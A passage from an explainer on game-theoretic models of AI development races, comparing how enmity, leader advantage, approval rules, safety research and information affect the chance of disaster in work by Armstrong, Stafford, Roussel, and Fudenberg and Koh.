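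Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in ability, and let *e* be the teams' enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to each other. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. To overtake the leader, the follower has to lower its safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so that is also what it can expect to earn by winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

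*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

If everyone knows everyone else's ability, the leader's advantage and the enmity between developers determine how safe the leader can be without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With the same enmity but an advantage of 0.2, the chance rises to 67%. If the advantage stays at 0.3 and the enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take every precaution.

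Armstrong and colleagues don't consider an approval rule, but their model can be extended to one that makes the leader take every precaution and leaves the follower free. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 1 − *Δ*. With an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is:

| Leader's advantage | No rule | Rule binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 30% |
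| 0.5 | 17% | 50% |

The rule makes a disaster much less likely in a close race, because the follower can overtake without cutting many corners. It makes a disaster more likely when the leader has a larger advantage, because the follower then has to cut far more corners to win. The leader loses in every row, so a government that cared mainly about winning would oppose the rule even where it made the world safer. Above an advantage of 0.6, the leader takes every precaution anyway and still wins.

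These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one winner, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and that no team considers losing worse than a disaster. A company that can come second and still sell its model has less reason to take risks. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

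*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the follower catch up over time. Two countries gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a country can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

They find that a follower usually waits if it doesn't much mind losing or has little chance of winning, so the danger rises when it catches up. But if it badly wants to win and its weaker technology has a decent chance of working, it takes the risk while still behind. The danger then falls when it catches up, because it can deploy something equally powerful more safely.

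An approval rule that let Chinese developers catch up could therefore make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how hostile the two countries were and how capable the follower already was. When the model has three countries, two leaders and one follower can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie. Two American companies bound by the rule, with a Chinese competitor some months behind, are in roughly that position, although the model is about governments.

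Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely overall if it improves safety only slightly. In one of their examples, the countries are only moderately hostile. If the most powerful version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster, the follower holds back until it catches up. Once the chance falls below about 17%, both countries deploy that version at every stage. A large improvement in safety still helps.

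The model assumes that losing is never as bad as a disaster, and that a country that fully masters the technology can use it without risk. Most of the results held when Stafford and colleagues dropped the second assumption. In every version, less hostility between the countries either reduced the danger or left it unchanged, so improving relations is a safer aim than engineering a gap of the right size.

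Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a leading country would pause even if its rival kept racing. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

Consider a leader that would win 88% of the time if both countries raced, where second place is worth nothing. By their formulas, the leader does better to pause once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 1.4. The follower keeps racing until the loss exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower doesn't. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but also cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to under 6%. If second place were worth 0.3, the follower would stop racing once the loss reached about 2.2.

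So a country can have a selfish reason to wait even if others don't, as long as it is well ahead and takes the danger seriously. The model treats the race as a single decision and ends when somebody wins, but the loser could go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can keep changing speed as they watch each other. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, the leader can choose to stop and let safety research catch up, even while the follower races to close the gap. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible.

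In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two companies find it harder to hold back if they can hide what they have built, because one of them could secretly gain a large lead. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's abilities. Their teams choose how careful to be only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they release new models every few months.

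Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a follower adds no danger while it is behind. That would be true if the leader's safety work also protected people from the follower's model. A patch for vulnerable software protects people whichever model an attacker uses, but a filter on the leader's chatbot protects them only from that chatbot.
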